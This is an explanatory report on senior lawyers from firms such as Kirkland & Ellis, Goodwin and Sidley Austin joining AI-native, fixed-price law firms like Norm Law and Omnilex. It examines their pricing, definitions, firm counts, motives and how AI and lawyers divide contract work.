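# Former Kirkland &amp; Ellis and Goodwin partners at fixed-price AI law firms

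## The October 2026 report and how large law firms work

An AI-native law firm is built from the start to have artificial intelligence do the first pass of legal work and lawyers review the output. Many of these firms charge a fixed price agreed with the client before the work begins, whereas business lawyers have traditionally charged by the hour. The firms began to appear in numbers in 2025, and many serve start-ups. They have recruited some of their staff from large law firms, known in the United States as "Big Law", which have hundreds or thousands of lawyers and act mainly for companies and investors.

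On 15 October 2026 the Swedish business paper Realtid published Colliander (2026), *Toppjurister lämnar storbyråerna för AI-byråer* ("Top lawyers leave the large firms for AI firms"), which reported that the big American firms were losing senior lawyers to a new sort of competitor. According to Realtid's summary of the article, partners from Kirkland & Ellis and Goodwin were going to AI firms with fixed prices. Colliander drew on a Reuters survey of the AI firms and their recruits and an article on the trade news site Artificial Lawyer about one partner's move, both from the day before.

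There is very little evidence for the plural "partners". Colliander names only one person who made the move, Leon Johnson, who now runs the American business of Omnilex, an AI law firm from Zurich. He was last a partner at Goodwin in San Francisco and worked at Kirkland & Ellis before that, so both firm names come from his career. Colliander adds that Johnson is not alone, but supports this only with Reuters' count of at least 60 AI-focused firms in an industry directory, which is weak evidence of how many partners have joined such firms. Reuters may have gathered further names, but Colliander gives none. The article's Swedish examples, a private-equity-backed group of firms and a working group at the Swedish Bar Association, involve nobody from either American firm.

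Partners also leave large firms for reasons that have nothing to do with AI law firms. Hindustan Times' *Big law is being shaken up—and not by AI* (2026) described a wave of poaching that may be an early sign of a change in the American firms' business model, and did not attribute the upheaval to AI. Other lawyers go to AI companies that are not law firms. According to Law360's *BigLaw Talent Flows To AI Firms, Often Beyond Legal*, dozens left top firms in 2026 for Anthropic, OpenAI, the legal software company Harvey and others, often to do work outside the law. Neither group belongs in a count of defections to AI-native law firms.

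### Partners, associates and the billable hour

Johnson's two former employers are typical of these firms. Kirkland & Ellis lists private equity, mergers and acquisitions, investment fund formation, restructurings and high-stakes litigation among its main lines of work. On a web page relaying a Bloomberg Law article, Goodwin (2026) reports a staff of 3,000 attorneys and business professionals and revenue of more than $2.7 billion for the previous year.

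In such a firm, a partner is a senior lawyer who leads the work for clients. Equity partners also own a share of the firm and divide its profits. Below the partners, salaried lawyers called associates traditionally do most of the drafting, research and document review. When one company buys another, for example, the partner advises on the terms and negotiates the contested ones, while associates check the target's contracts for problems (due diligence), draft the agreements and keep the documents in order. *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* (Wooff, 2026) quotes Michael Pierson, co-founder of Pierson Ferdinand, as saying that AI now delivers first drafts, summaries, due diligence and indexing there, work that his generation did as junior associates and billed to clients.

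Hourly billing makes the arrangement profitable. Each lawyer has an hourly rate and records the time spent on each client's work, and the client pays that rate for these billable hours. The firm pays its associates a salary and bills their time for more than they cost, and the surplus goes to the equity partners. A partner with several busy associates can therefore earn more than one person's hours would bring in. Leverage is the number of associates and other salaried lawyers per partner. People in the trade call this structure a pyramid because it has a few owners on top of many salaried lawyers.

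Partners' profits thus depend on how many salaried lawyers each partner has, how many hours those lawyers bill, and how far their rates exceed their cost to the firm. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Native Firms Are Luring Frustrated Lawyers Away From Big Law* reports that the $2 million annualized revenue of General Legal, a young AI-native firm, is less than a fifth of the average Kirkland & Ellis partner's annual profits. The average Kirkland partner therefore makes more than $10 million a year.

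Holland & Knight's *AI Native Firms Gain Foothold in Changing Legal Industry* (2026) summarizes a Law360 article for which two of the firm's lawyers were interviewed. It notes that the new firms use AI for repeatable steps such as the first draft of a contract, which lower-level associates typically handle, and that work done by AI does not count toward billable hours. If software drafts in minutes what took an associate a day, a firm that bills by the hour has one less day to bill. It can raise its rates, find its associates other work, or stop charging by time.

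A fixed price is a fee that the firm and the client agree in advance for a defined piece of work or period, however long the work takes. General Legal charges $500 to review and negotiate a contract of three to 50 pages. Norm Law, an American firm owned by an AI software company, charges by the deal, and Three Points Law, which advises young technology businesses, charges a monthly retainer (both examples come from Wooff). Under each arrangement, the firm still pays for its lawyers' hours but no longer sells them, so it makes more profit when a job goes quickly and absorbs the extra cost when one takes longer than expected.

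AI and fixed prices often come together, but either can exist without the other, although Realtid presents them as one business model. Whitney Stefko, who directs legal operations at Ford, says in Law360's *Legal Ops Teams Grapple With Slew Of 'AI Native' Firms* that most corporate legal departments can already get project-based pricing from their regular firms, and that most flat fees are still based on an hourly model. Pierson Ferdinand, which employs no associates and uses AI to do the work they would have done, still bills most clients by the hour, at rates it describes as lower. Covenant, a firm for investors in private markets, charges a fixed fee for its largely automated review of investment documents and hourly rates for what its lawyers do beyond that.

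### What makes a firm AI-native

The term "AI-native" has no settled meaning. Logan Brown, the founder of the AI-powered firm Soxton, is quoted in Joyner's *What Exactly Is an AI-Native Law Firm?* as doubting that there is an agreed definition, and she advises prospective clients to ask each firm what it means by the term. Most definitions depend on how a firm began. Vajpei and Mishra (2025), in *The AI-native law firm*, write that the new firms have based their service on AI from the start, while older firms fit the technology onto an existing structure. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Native Firms, Built by Private Equity, Will Strain Legacy Model* (2026) likewise describes a firm built from the ground up with AI in its service delivery, pricing and workflow. Artificial Lawyer's *The New Model Army Has Arrived* (2025) focuses instead on who does the work. It calls these firms "NewMods", short for new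 model law firms, and finds that although their structures differ, in all of them AI does most of the legal work in place of a pyramid of associates.

Matt Pollins has had to turn such descriptions into a rule for deciding which firms to list in the AI Firm Index, an online directory of AI-native firms that he launched in March 2026 and runs. Pollins is a former partner at the law firm CMS and co-founder of the legal technology company Lupl. In Legal IT Insider's *AI-native law firm index hits 40 listings*, published that April, he goes through a client's engagement from start to finish and identifies where an AI-native firm differs.

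Pollins begins with intake, the way a new request reaches the firm. Traditionally, the client exchanges emails with a partner or an associate. Many of the new firms instead take instructions through an automated system or an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with several steps), or receive requests in the client's own workplace chat. Some clients now arrive with a first draft written by AI. Pollins finds that the new firms have built their intake to accept these drafts, while other lawyers complain about them.

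He looks for a price list published online. Most of the firms he counts as AI-native have one, or have an AI assistant that quotes a price immediately, so clients know the cost before they hire anyone. His example is General Legal's $500 contract. Other firms usually quote a price after a consultation.

Legal IT Insider considers the order of the work perhaps the biggest difference. In a firm that has only bought AI tools, a client emails a question, and nothing happens until the lawyer gets to it, opens a product such as Harvey or Legora for help, and replies. In an AI-native firm, the contract or question goes to the AI first, and a draft response is ready by the time the lawyer finishes the day's meetings. The lawyer handles whatever the AI has flagged as needing a human decision and releases the rest. Pollins describes that last step as "rubber stamp it", which leaves unclear how closely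 anyone reads the draft.

Of the three tests, sending work to AI first is the most telling because it changes the lawyers' role. A conventional firm could add a price list and an intake form to its website within weeks without changing what its associates do. The AI test is also the hardest to check from outside, because visitors to the website cannot see whether a lawyer or AI wrote the first draft.

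Using AI cannot be what separates the new firms from large ones, because large firms use it too. In Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows*, firms reported strong use and attributed it to their lawyers' enthusiasm, though they supplied the data themselves and chose which questions to answer. By September 2026, Artificial Lawyer's *Why NewMod, Not AI-First?* (2026) was arguing that the term "AI-native" no longer matched reality, because it was hard to think of a major firm without lawyers who worked that way. According to Law360's *Goodwin Joining BigLaw Firms Embracing AI-Native Trend*, Goodwin plans to become "AI-native" by giving every employee access to AI tools and having 90% of them use the tools in their everyday work by the end of 2026. By Pollins's tests, adopting tools does not make a firm AI-native, however thoroughly it does so. One of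 his applicants, a firm of around 500 lawyers that was 50 to 60 years old, regarded itself as AI-native, and he wanted to find out whether it had "just bought Harvey or Legora".

Harvey and Legora, by contrast, supply software to lawyers, who give the advice and answer for it. In Artificial Lawyer's *AI-Native Law Firm Directory Launches*, Pollins said his main test for the index was whether a business was a regulated entity, rather than a software subscription or an Uber-style service that matches clients with lawyers. Companies have been crossing this boundary. Omnilex, for example, started as a legal research tool. Goodman, in *The way that AI-native law firms handle legal tasks and processes*, observes that law firms have long spun out technology businesses, and that technology companies are now launching legal services and competing with law firms as regulated entities. Her British examples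 are Lawhive, a legal technology company that bought the law firm Woodstock Legal Services, and Garfield, the first AI-native firm licensed by the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

All these labels are used loosely. Eudia, a Californian legal technology supplier, opened a law firm called Eudia Counsel in Arizona. Pollins lists Eudia as AI-native and uses "AI augmented" for firms that fall short of that. But The Global Legal Post's *A fancy deck and a round of funding* reports that Eudia launched Eudia Counsel as the world's first AI-augmented law firm.

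### Counting the firms

The AI Firm Index is the closest thing to a census of these firms. Pollins started it about a year before the launch as a document for his own use, because he could not keep up with the press announcements. The published figures are below, alongside Realtid's October figure.

| Date in 2026 | Firms listed | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| March, at launch | 23 | Pollins, in Legal IT Insider |
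| 30 March | 27 | Artificial Lawyer |
| April | 40 | Legal IT Insider |
| Early June | 50, of them 26 in the United States | Pollins, in Law360 |
| October | At least 60, in a directory without a name | Reuters, as relayed by Colliander |

The two March figures are probably compatible, since Pollins could easily have added four firms between opening the directory and Artificial Lawyer's article about it. The October figure may or may not come from Pollins's directory, because Colliander calls the source only an industry directory. The figure is about what one would expect of the AI Firm Index four months after it reached 50, and Colliander's remark that some of the listed firms do not call themselves AI-native would fit a list that includes Eudia. Neither point proves that the two lists are the same, so the figures of 50 and 60 may come from lists with different rules.

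New firms kept launching in between. Artificial Lawyer's *NewMods*, a running list of its coverage, records the launches of Brahe in July, Athena in August, and Vetta and the patent firm Fearn in September. But the totals also depend on which firms Pollins includes, and he has kept revising his criteria. In March he was including legal service providers "in the broadest sense", such as licensed conveyancers, who handle property transfers, and he hoped to add the AI-native units of larger law firms. By June he had turned down a number of applicants because he could not make the case that they were AI-native, and he was looking for automated intake and for subscriptions or flat fees. Adding the large firms' units would sharply increase the count even if nobody founded a new firm. Strictly requiring AI to do the first pass would probably reduce it.

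Applicants have good reason to press for inclusion. Pollins compares the moment to the dot-com era, when a company could multiply its value by adding "dot-com" to its name. In March he already suspected that the argument over definitions might end because every law firm would call itself AI-native. The index also counts each firm once regardless of size, so General Legal, with 14 full-time lawyers, counts the same as the applicant with 500 would.

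## Who has moved and why

Reports of lawyers leaving large firms for AI tend to group together partners who join AI law firms, younger lawyers who found them, and lawyers who take jobs at companies that sell AI, although these people give up different things. Realtid's headline is about the partners. Two of them, Leon Johnson and John Budetti, were partners at Kirkland & Ellis, but both left in 2023 for other large firms.

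### Johnson and Budetti

Johnson moved from Kirkland to Goodwin's San Francisco office in September 2023. Goodwin's announcement stressed his experience in late-stage growth equity, which means buying stakes in established companies that are still expanding fast. He told Law.com, in an article that Goodwin (2023) posted on its website, that the growth equity market had shifted after a ten-year boom and he wanted a firm with the expertise he now needed. Realtid reported that by October 2026 he was managing partner of Omnilex's American business. Omnilex fits the subject of this report because *The business law firm*, the website of its legal practice, commits the firm to agreeing scope and price in writing before work begins.

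John Budetti spent almost 17 years at Kirkland before moving in April 2023 to lead Paul Hastings' investment funds practice. Bloomberg Law's *Paul Hastings Sees Departure of Investment Funds Practice Head* (2024) reports that he left in October 2024, after which his LinkedIn page listed his employer as "Team Budetti" and his role as full-time parent and provider of market insights. Legaltech News' *Former Kirkland, Paul Hastings Partner John Budetti Joins Hybrid Firm Norm Law* (2026) covers his next move, which came 21 months after he left Paul Hastings.

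His new firm also only loosely fits the headline's "fixed prices". Chowdhry (2026), in *Norm Law Adds John Budetti As Partner And Co-Head*, writes that Norm Law bases its fees on outcomes "rather than relying exclusively on hourly billing", which leaves room for some hourly work.

### Norm Law's other partners

Norm Law opened in November 2025 and has since announced at least 14 partners besides Budetti. The best known is its chairman, Mike Schmidtberger, who led the executive committee of Sidley Austin, a firm of more than 2,100 lawyers, from 2018 to 2025. Sidley requires its chair to step aside after turning 65. According to Bloomberg Law's *Former Sidley Leader Embraces ‘Future,’ Joining AI Law Firm* (2026), Schmidtberger gave up the chair under that rule in spring 2025, stayed on as a partner, and retired in December. He joined Norm Law in January.

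David Sorin and Mike Rupe joined Norm Law with him. Pulse 2.0's *Norm Law Names Former Sidley Austin Chair Mike Schmidtberger As Chairman* reports that Sorin left Brown Rudnick in 2025 to work on new ways of serving clients with AI, which led him to Norm Law. Rupe came from Cadwalader, where he led the special situations practice. Bill Mone followed from Ropes & Gray. Artificial Lawyer's *NewMod Norm Law Hires Ex-Ropes & Gray Partner Bill Mone* called such hires "a big deal" because many firms of the new type review routine contracts rather than take on top-tier deals.

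Most of the later arrivals from large firms came from Sidley. In April 2026 Norm Law (2026) announced that it had hired Alan Weil, Sidley's former global head of real estate, and quoted Schmidtberger on the many years the two had practised together. Jay Baris, a funds lawyer whom Norm Law (2026) introduced in May, had been a partner and later senior counsel at Sidley. In July Norm Law (2026) added two more Sidley partners, Monique Gallego and Adam Verstandig. Ben Nager brought a three-person team that handles state securities filings, according to Pulse 2.0's *Norm Law Adds Ben Nager, Shelley Azizi, And Jack McCann*. Counting Schmidtberger, six of Norm Law's 15 announced partners are Sidley alumni. Recruiting lawyers was part of Schmidtberger's job from the start, so much of this pattern probably reflects his contacts rather than a broad revolt against large firms.

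Three others came from companies' legal departments. Justin Rattigan was general counsel of the investor Bain Capital Ventures, according to Chowdhry's *Norm Law* (2026), and now runs the venture capital practice with Sam Lipson, a former Pillsbury partner. Sander Ash was deputy general counsel of the property company Safehold. Lindsey Savage ran commercial contracts at the investment firm Blackstone, according to LawFuel's *AI Law Firm Norm Law Opens DC Office* (2026).

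| Lawyer | Announced | Last known post | New post | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Schmidtberger | January 2026 | Retired partner, Sidley Austin | Chairman; head of investment funds and regulatory, Norm Law | Bloomberg Law |
| David Sorin | January 2026 | Co-chair of technology group, Brown Rudnick, until 2025 | Head of private equity and venture capital, Norm Law | Pulse 2.0 |
| Mike Rupe | January 2026 | Partner, Cadwalader | Head of private credit and business development, Norm Law | Pulse 2.0 |
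| Bill Mone | By 21 April 2026 | Partner, Ropes & Gray | Head of private equity, Norm Law | Artificial Lawyer |
| Alan Weil | 21 April 2026 | Partner, Sidley Austin | Head of real estate, Norm Law | Norm Law |
| Jay Baris | 6 May 2026 | Senior counsel, Sidley Austin | Partner, investment funds, Norm Law | Norm Law |
| Sam Lipson | May 2026 | Partner, Pillsbury | Co-head of emerging companies and venture capital, Norm Law | Chowdhry |
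| Justin Rattigan | May 2026 | General counsel, Bain Capital Ventures | Co-head of emerging companies and venture capital, Norm Law | Chowdhry |
| John Budetti | July 2026 | Partner, Paul Hastings, until 2024 | Co-head of global private capital funds, Norm Law | Chowdhry |
| Monique Gallego | 16 July 2026 | Partner, Sidley Austin | Head of tax, Norm Law | Norm Law |
| Adam Verstandig | 16 July 2026 | Partner, Sidley Austin | Partner, real estate, Norm Law | Norm Law |
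| Sander Ash | 16 July 2026 | Deputy general counsel, Safehold | Partner, real estate, Norm Law | Norm Law |
| Katelyn Kimber | 11 August 2026 | Private funds lawyer | Partner, private funds, Norm Law | LawFuel |
| Lindsey Savage | 11 August 2026 | Head of commercial contracts, Blackstone | Partner, technology transactions, Norm Law | LawFuel |
| Ben Nager | After May 2026 | Securities filings lawyer, Sidley Austin | Partner, private funds, Norm Law | Pulse 2.0 |
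| Leon Johnson | October 2026 | Private equity partner, Goodwin | Managing partner of the US business, Omnilex | Realtid |

### Lawyers who found their own firms

The founders of AI law firms are mostly younger, and many never became partners. Bloomberg Law's July 2026 report on recruitment found that many left large firms early in their careers to serve young companies and entrepreneurs. Logan Brown, 30, a former Cooley associate, launched Soxton in December 2025. JP Mohler, 36, was an associate at WilmerHale and Cooley before he and two co-founders started General Legal through Y Combinator, a programme that funds and coaches start-ups. Sam Shaddox and Matt Souza began their careers at Perkins Coie, then spent years in the legal departments of technology companies before opening Talairis Law Group in May 2026.

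Almost all of General Legal's full-time lawyers came from large firms. Moritz, a San Francisco firm, has also hired from the large firms Cooley, Fenwick & West and Goodwin. This is Goodwin's second connection with AI law firms, though Bloomberg Law calls the recruits attorneys and does not say that any was a partner.

Some founders are more senior. Chris Kercher spent 17 years at the litigation firm Quinn Emanuel and built its AI practice before leaving in August 2026 to start his own firm (LawFuel, *Quinn Emanuel’s “AI evangelist” quits to build the anti-pyramid law firm*, 2026). The next month, Nic Vetta, formerly of Latham & Watkins, launched an AI law firm for businesses owned by private equity funds (LawFuel, *Ex-Latham Lawyer Launches ‘NewMod’ AI-Driven Law Firm Targeting Private Equity Clients*, 2026).

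Three Kirkland partners left together in 2026, but to found a litigation firm. Serret (2026), in *From Kirkland and Sidley to a Fresh Start*, reports that Kent Hayden, Brendan Ryan and Zac Ciullo set up Hayden Ryan & Ciullo in March because they saw room for "a smaller approach to big litigation". They pitched the firm on its size and focus.

### Lawyers who join AI companies

The best data on departures cover moves to AI companies such as Harvey. LawFuel's *Harvey Comes Calling As BigLaw Associates Trade the Billable Hour* (2026) summarizes a report by Firm Prospects, a company that tracks lawyers' careers. Firm Prospects recorded 15,988 moves into and out of the 200 highest-grossing American law firms in the first half of 2026. Of those, 46 (about 0.3%) were to AI companies. Harvey hired 22 of these lawyers, Anthropic eight, and OpenAI and Legora five each.

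Of the 46 lawyers in Firm Prospects' data, 40 were associates, one was counsel (a senior lawyer below partner) and five held partner-level titles. Fifteen became "legal engineers", lawyers who build AI tools for legal work, and the others went into research, sales and marketing, or strategy. Norm Law's partners advise clients, so they would not fit this group. Firm Prospects uses public sources, so it can miss people who change jobs without announcing it.

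People have also moved from legal AI companies to large law firms. In November 2026, Artificial Lawyer reported that the large firm HSF Kramer had hired six legal engineers from Norm Ai, the software company behind Norm Law. Two partners who joined Harvey in June 2023 returned to large firms within about 16 months: Gordon Moodie, formerly of Wachtell Lipton, went to Debevoise & Plimpton, and Suril Patel, formerly of Allen & Overy, went to Kirkland. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Loses 2nd Top Staffer, This Time To Kirkland & Ellis* (2024) cites the "stellar remuneration" at such firms in its account of the two moves.

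### The reasons people give

Nearly all the published reasons come from people with a new firm to promote. Shaddox told Bloomberg Law that lawyers keen on AI were "chafing at the slow pace of firm adoption" and either moving to firms that lead on AI or leaving altogether. He was describing other lawyers, since he had left private practice years earlier, and he runs a firm that benefits from their discontent.

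Goodwin has set aside about $25 million a year to buy and develop AI products, and hopes to free a million hours of its staff's time annually for more valuable work. But the budget is less than 1% of its revenue, and a firm can spend on software without changing how it works. Artificial Lawyer's *‘We Want To Be the Biggest Law Firm in the World’* (2026) reports that the founders of Moritz first sold AI to law firms, under the name Arcline, and gave up because their customers were barely changing and had incentives not to use the technology at scale. As former sellers to these firms, they have a stake in this explanation, but it fits the economics of hourly billing.

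Mohler's explanation is that mid-level associates are frustrated by a path to partnership that offers little control and years of deferred reward. General Legal gives all its full-time lawyers equity. This may well explain who joins General Legal, but it cannot explain why Johnson, Budetti or the Sidley partners moved, because they had already made partner.

Schmidtberger gave the most specific reason, and it is tied to his stage of life. He told Bloomberg Law that a visit to Norm Ai had changed his mind about what to do with his "post-Sidley time". In an email to Reuters (2026), he called the move a rare opportunity to help build a law firm from the ground up.

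Norm Law's other partners have commented mainly in press releases, where they praise the technology. Mone liked that it was built into the way deals get done, and Weil expected faster and more consistent results. Budetti said he had "looked hard at what is being built today". None of them complained about a former employer or mentioned money. Because these statements are also advertising, they are weak evidence of why the partners moved. Sorin's history is slightly stronger evidence because, according to Pulse 2.0, he left his old post to pursue AI-based services before he had settled on Norm Law.

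### A profit share and start-up equity

An equity partner receives a share of the firm's profits in cash every year until they leave. Shares in a start-up usually pay nothing until the company is sold or goes public. Before then, new investors reduce earlier shareholders' percentage stakes, and the company may fail.

Kirkland partners' pay is unusually hard to match. *Kirkland makes up 196 partners in silent promotions round* (Peacock, 2026) links to results showing revenue of more than $10 billion and average profits of about $11 million per equity partner. Over ten years, a partner earning that average would make $110 million before tax. Mohler hopes to build a company worth between $10 billion and $100 billion. If it sold for $10 billion, a lawyer would need to own 1.1% of the shares at the time of sale to match that $110 million. At $1.2 billion, Norm Ai's valuation in its latest funding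 round, the lawyer would need about 9%, far more than most people who join after the founders ever own. The Kirkland partner also gets the money sooner and with much less risk.

General Legal is far from either valuation. Its annualized revenue of $2 million is about $143,000 for each of its 14 full-time lawyers, and it must also pay for software and other staff out of that. The $11.5 million it has raised from investors probably covers part of the salaries.

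Associates, unlike partners, give up a salary and an uncertain chance of partnership several years away, so one who doubts ever making equity partner may reasonably prefer shares now. Schmidtberger had already retired and Budetti had been without a law firm for almost two years, so neither gave up a current profit share. The six people on the list who appear to have come straight from partnerships to Norm Law (Rupe, Mone, Weil, Lipson, Gallego and Verstandig) took a bigger financial step, as did Johnson. The size of that step is impossible to judge because Norm Law's announcements do not give anyone's pay and not every partner receives a share of profits.

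### Whether clients follow

A recruit's value to a new firm depends heavily on which clients follow. Recruiters use the term "book of business" for the work a partner can bring. Forward Lateral's *Lateral Hiring Market*, a review of hiring in 2025, found that large firms especially wanted experienced lawyers with portable business.

Clients who trust a partner have good reason to follow that partner to a new firm, but a partner seldom handles a large deal alone. When Budetti left Kirkland in 2023, Paul Hastings also hired four other partners who came directly from Kirkland or had recently worked there, according to The Global Legal Post's *Paul Hastings hires global investment funds chair in New York*. They had experience in funds, transactions, tax and regulation, and clients who had used them together could continue to do so. Norm Law is trying to assemble similar coverage. Explaining the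 appointment of a head of tax in July 2026, Schmidtberger said that institutional clients "do not buy practice areas in isolation". Conflicts of interest can also prevent a client from following a partner, because the new firm may already act for the other side.

Nager's practice may be among the easiest to transfer. Fund managers need filings in many states, the work recurs, and the lawyer, counsel and paralegal who handled it at Sidley have moved together. Johnson's practice would be harder to move. His profile on Goodwin's website, *Leon E. Johnson*, lists eight investments by the private equity firm Thoma Bravo, one of them in a $420 million financing round. All eight predate his time at Goodwin, so they do not show whether Thoma Bravo followed him there. When it announced his arrival, Goodwin offered private equity clients support for deals of that size in debt finance, tax, intellectual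 property and employment law, among other fields. Omnilex advertises six practice areas to "modern companies". Unless it hires widely, Johnson will probably need different clients from those he built his career on.

Bain Capital Ventures is the clearest public case of a client staying with a lawyer. It told Chowdhry that it would continue working with Rattigan at Norm Law, but it was his employer and has invested in Norm Ai. Norm Law's announcements of its recruits from Sidley name no clients that followed them.

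### How large the losses are

In October 2026 Kirkland promoted at least 196 lawyers to partner. The research company Pirical counted them by tracking changes of title on the firm's website, so the figure can include partners without a share of the profits. Peacock compares it with 228 promotions in 2025 and 200 in 2024. The two former Kirkland partners now at AI law firms had left Kirkland three years earlier. Even if they had gone directly to those firms, their departure would be a trivial loss compared with the number of new partners.

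Hiring figures are a better comparison than promotions, which measure how fast a firm replaces its partners and are a poor guide to who leaves. The 200 largest American firms hired 3,009 partners from elsewhere in 2025, about 10% more than the year before, according to Forward Lateral. Norm Law's 15 announced partners plus Johnson equal about 0.5% of that number, and only seven of those 16 appear to have come directly from a partnership at a large law firm. Other AI firms have surely hired partners who are not on this list, but they would need to have hired well over a hundred to bring the total to 5%.

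Ordinary turnover is also high. Average three-year retention at the 200 largest firms is 76% for partners and 52% for associates, according to LawNext. Many former partners join conventional rivals. Law360's *Modern Lawyer* reports, for example, that Akin Gump hired a partner from Kirkland to lead its music practice.

The collapse of Weil Gotshal gives a sense of how many partner departures can endanger a firm. *'Seismic changes'* (Ryan, 2026) reported that almost 30 partners had left between the start of the year and mid-September 2026, nearly twice the 16 named above. It also reported that Michael Aiello, Weil's head of corporate work, was taking a team to Cravath, another long-established firm. At the end of October, Artificial Lawyer described Weil as facing its end, in an article that also reported the launch of Dexterity Law, a new-model firm.

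Headcounts would understate the damage to large firms if a few departing partners took very large clients with them, or if AI firms hired away the associates large firms choose their future partners from. Bloomberg Law's July report suggested that AI-native firms were taking talent from large firms but perhaps not market share. Schmidtberger expects Norm Law to "coexist very comfortably with Big Law". Outsiders will find it harder to check for any damage at Kirkland, because the firm stopped announcing its promotions in 2025 and said in October 2026 that it would no longer publish its financial results.

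## How AI and lawyers divide the work

According to Colliander, Leon Johnson says that AI produces the work at Omnilex and a lawyer then reviews and signs it. Much also depends on who decides which question the AI should answer, how much of the document the lawyer reads, and who talks to the other side. Omnilex's *Structured execution. Lawyer-led responsibility* describes seven stages between a client's first request and the finished advice. It is marketing, so it is better evidence of how Omnilex intends to work than of what its lawyers do in practice.

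### One supplier contract, step by step

Suppose a software start-up wants to rent servers, and the supplier has sent its standard contract. The start-up has no lawyer on staff. It wants to know what it would be agreeing to and which terms to try to change.

Founders begin by sending Omnilex the contract and explaining what their business does, the outcome they want, which country's or state's law applies, their deadline, their commercial priorities and how much risk they will accept. A lawyer helps define the request where necessary. Founders may need the most help deciding how much risk to accept, because they can't find that out from the contract. For example, if its servers fail for a day, one start-up might lose only a little goodwill, while another might break its promises to every customer.

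The responsible lawyer then writes down the scope before any other work starts. The scope lists the legal questions, what the client will receive and when, and what the firm is assuming or leaving out. For the server contract, it might include a marked-up copy and a summary for the founders but exclude tax. It also specifies how much checking the job needs. The lawyer decides this before the AI has analysed the contract, and may have to reconsider if a routine-looking agreement contains something odd. Omnilex promises to agree any change of scope with the client explicitly.

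Next, the AI system sorts the documents, parties, dates and obligations, and lists contradictions and missing information. For example, the contract may refer to a schedule of service levels that the supplier never attached. The system should report that the schedule is missing, and a person has to get it. If nobody notices, the advice can be wrong even if the rest of the analysis is accurate. Chambers, which ranks law firms, calls it "boundary failure" when software correctly analyses the documents it has but misses a qualification in a schedule or related agreement.

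The system then writes the first draft of the legal work. Omnilex's *Contract law for businesses* explains that the system extracts the clauses, compares them with the client's preferred positions and flags each departure with a link to the clause. In a sample review of a commercial agreement, Omnilex shows 12 findings and eight proposed changes to the wording (redlines) awaiting a lawyer's approval. It describes four of the findings, which would mean the following in the server contract.

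| Finding in Omnilex's sample | Clause | What it would mean for the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Liability cap below preferred position | 12.3 | The most the supplier would have to pay if things go wrong is less than the start-up wants |
| Termination for convenience missing | 14 | The start-up cannot leave early just because it has changed its plans |
| 24-month automatic renewal with six months' notice | 2.1 | A founder who forgets to give notice half a year ahead commits the company to two more years |
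| Indemnity broader than market standard | 15.2 | The start-up promises to cover more of the supplier's losses than customers usually do |

The sample carries the label "12 of 12 traced to source". The links save the lawyer from hunting through the contract, but they don't prove that the findings are correct or complete. A link to clause 15.2 shows that the contract contains an indemnity, but judging whether it is broader than the market standard requires knowing what other companies have agreed. The system may also have missed other issues. Chambers calls this "silent omission" and finds that it happens when a clause has unexpected wording, sits in an out-of-the-way part of the contract or is spread over several documents.

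The comparison also needs a standard. A large company may have a playbook, a written list of the terms it prefers and the compromises it will accept. A start-up facing its first serious supplier contract probably has none, so the lawyer must supply the positions or rely on market practice.

After the first draft, Omnilex's lawyers check the legal sources, factual assumptions, reasoning and drafting, and consider whether the advice suits the client's aims. Here the hard part is choosing which of the eight changes to push for, since a small customer is unlikely to get them all from a large supplier. The liability cap may matter most if an outage would expose the start-up to claims from its own customers. A calendar reminder would solve much of the problem with the renewal clause. Omnilex's *A law firm designed for how legal work should operate today* says that ambiguous, strategic, sensitive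 and high-risk questions always get direct attention from a lawyer. It sets no threshold for these categories, so either the system has to flag such a question or the lawyer has to spot it.

The lawyer and the system then run further checks on citations, facts and reasoning. A second lawyer reads the work "where appropriate".

Negotiation is not among the seven stages, presumably because many matters do not need it. Omnilex's *Built for businesses that expect more from legal work* tells start-ups that lawyers step in when it is needed. Suppose the supplier accepts four of the changes, rejects three and rewrites the last. The AI can compare the two versions and list every difference within minutes. The lawyer and the founders must decide whether to give way, and most of what they need to know is outside the documents: how much the supplier wants their business, whether a competitor would offer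 better terms, and how soon they need the servers.

Finally, the named lawyer approves the marked-up contract, a clause-by-clause risk analysis and a summary, and takes responsibility for all three. That approval covers the advice, but a director of the start-up still has to decide whether to sign the contract.

### Omnilex's software and its law firm

Omnilex sold software before it gave legal advice. The company was probably founded in 2024, although its founders may have begun work the year before. Colliander dates its founding to 2023, but Omnilex's *Marco Henri*, a profile of the chief executive, gives 2024 and says the company was previously called Ailegis. startup.ch's *Ailegis* gives the founding date as August 2024.

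Lawyers in Switzerland and Germany rely heavily on commentaries, reference works that explain a statute article by article, and publishers charge for them. For its research tool, Omnilex used AI to write a commentary on free statutes and court decisions, aiming to replace the paid literature. By November 2025 it had more than 200,000 annotations, according to Artificial Lawyer's *OmniLex Bags $4.5m For Legal Research + AI Commentary* (2025). The same article reported a $4.5 million seed round (an early investment in a young company) led by the Swiss investor Founderful.

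This history complicates the promise that every legal conclusion has a source. Omnilex's *The AI workspace for legal professionals* counts just over a million sources in the database, including the company's own AI-drafted commentary. Omnilex clearly labels the commentary and links it to statutes and cases, but a lawyer who checks a draft only against the commentary is comparing one AI text with another.

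The law firm came later and uses the company's AI. Its first American work, under Johnson, is corporate governance for start-ups, venture capital financings and commercial contracts. The governance work is largely paperwork for board and shareholder decisions, such as a consent to issue shares. In a venture financing, investors buy a stake in a young company. Omnilex's *World-class legal. Always on* lists the documents it prepares for such rounds, including term sheets, share purchase agreements, shareholders' agreements and side letters. Much of this work follows familiar patterns, so it is a sensible place to start with AI drafting. But Omnilex's record is in Swiss and German law, and its American research coverage was still in testing in November 2025. Its success in Zurich is therefore weak evidence of how the firm will do in San Francisco.

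Most of the 150-plus client organisations in Colliander's article appear to buy software. In November 2025 Artificial Lawyer reported that more than 120 organisations, including Bayer's pharmaceutical business, had adopted the research tool. If nearly all of them stayed, they make up about four-fifths of Colliander's later total. Omnilex's *200+ enterprises we work with* gives a higher figure and introduces these customers by describing a workspace where in-house legal teams do their own research and drafting. Stanford CodeX's *Omnilex*, an entry in a university index of legal technology companies, lists subscriptions as the company's source of revenue.

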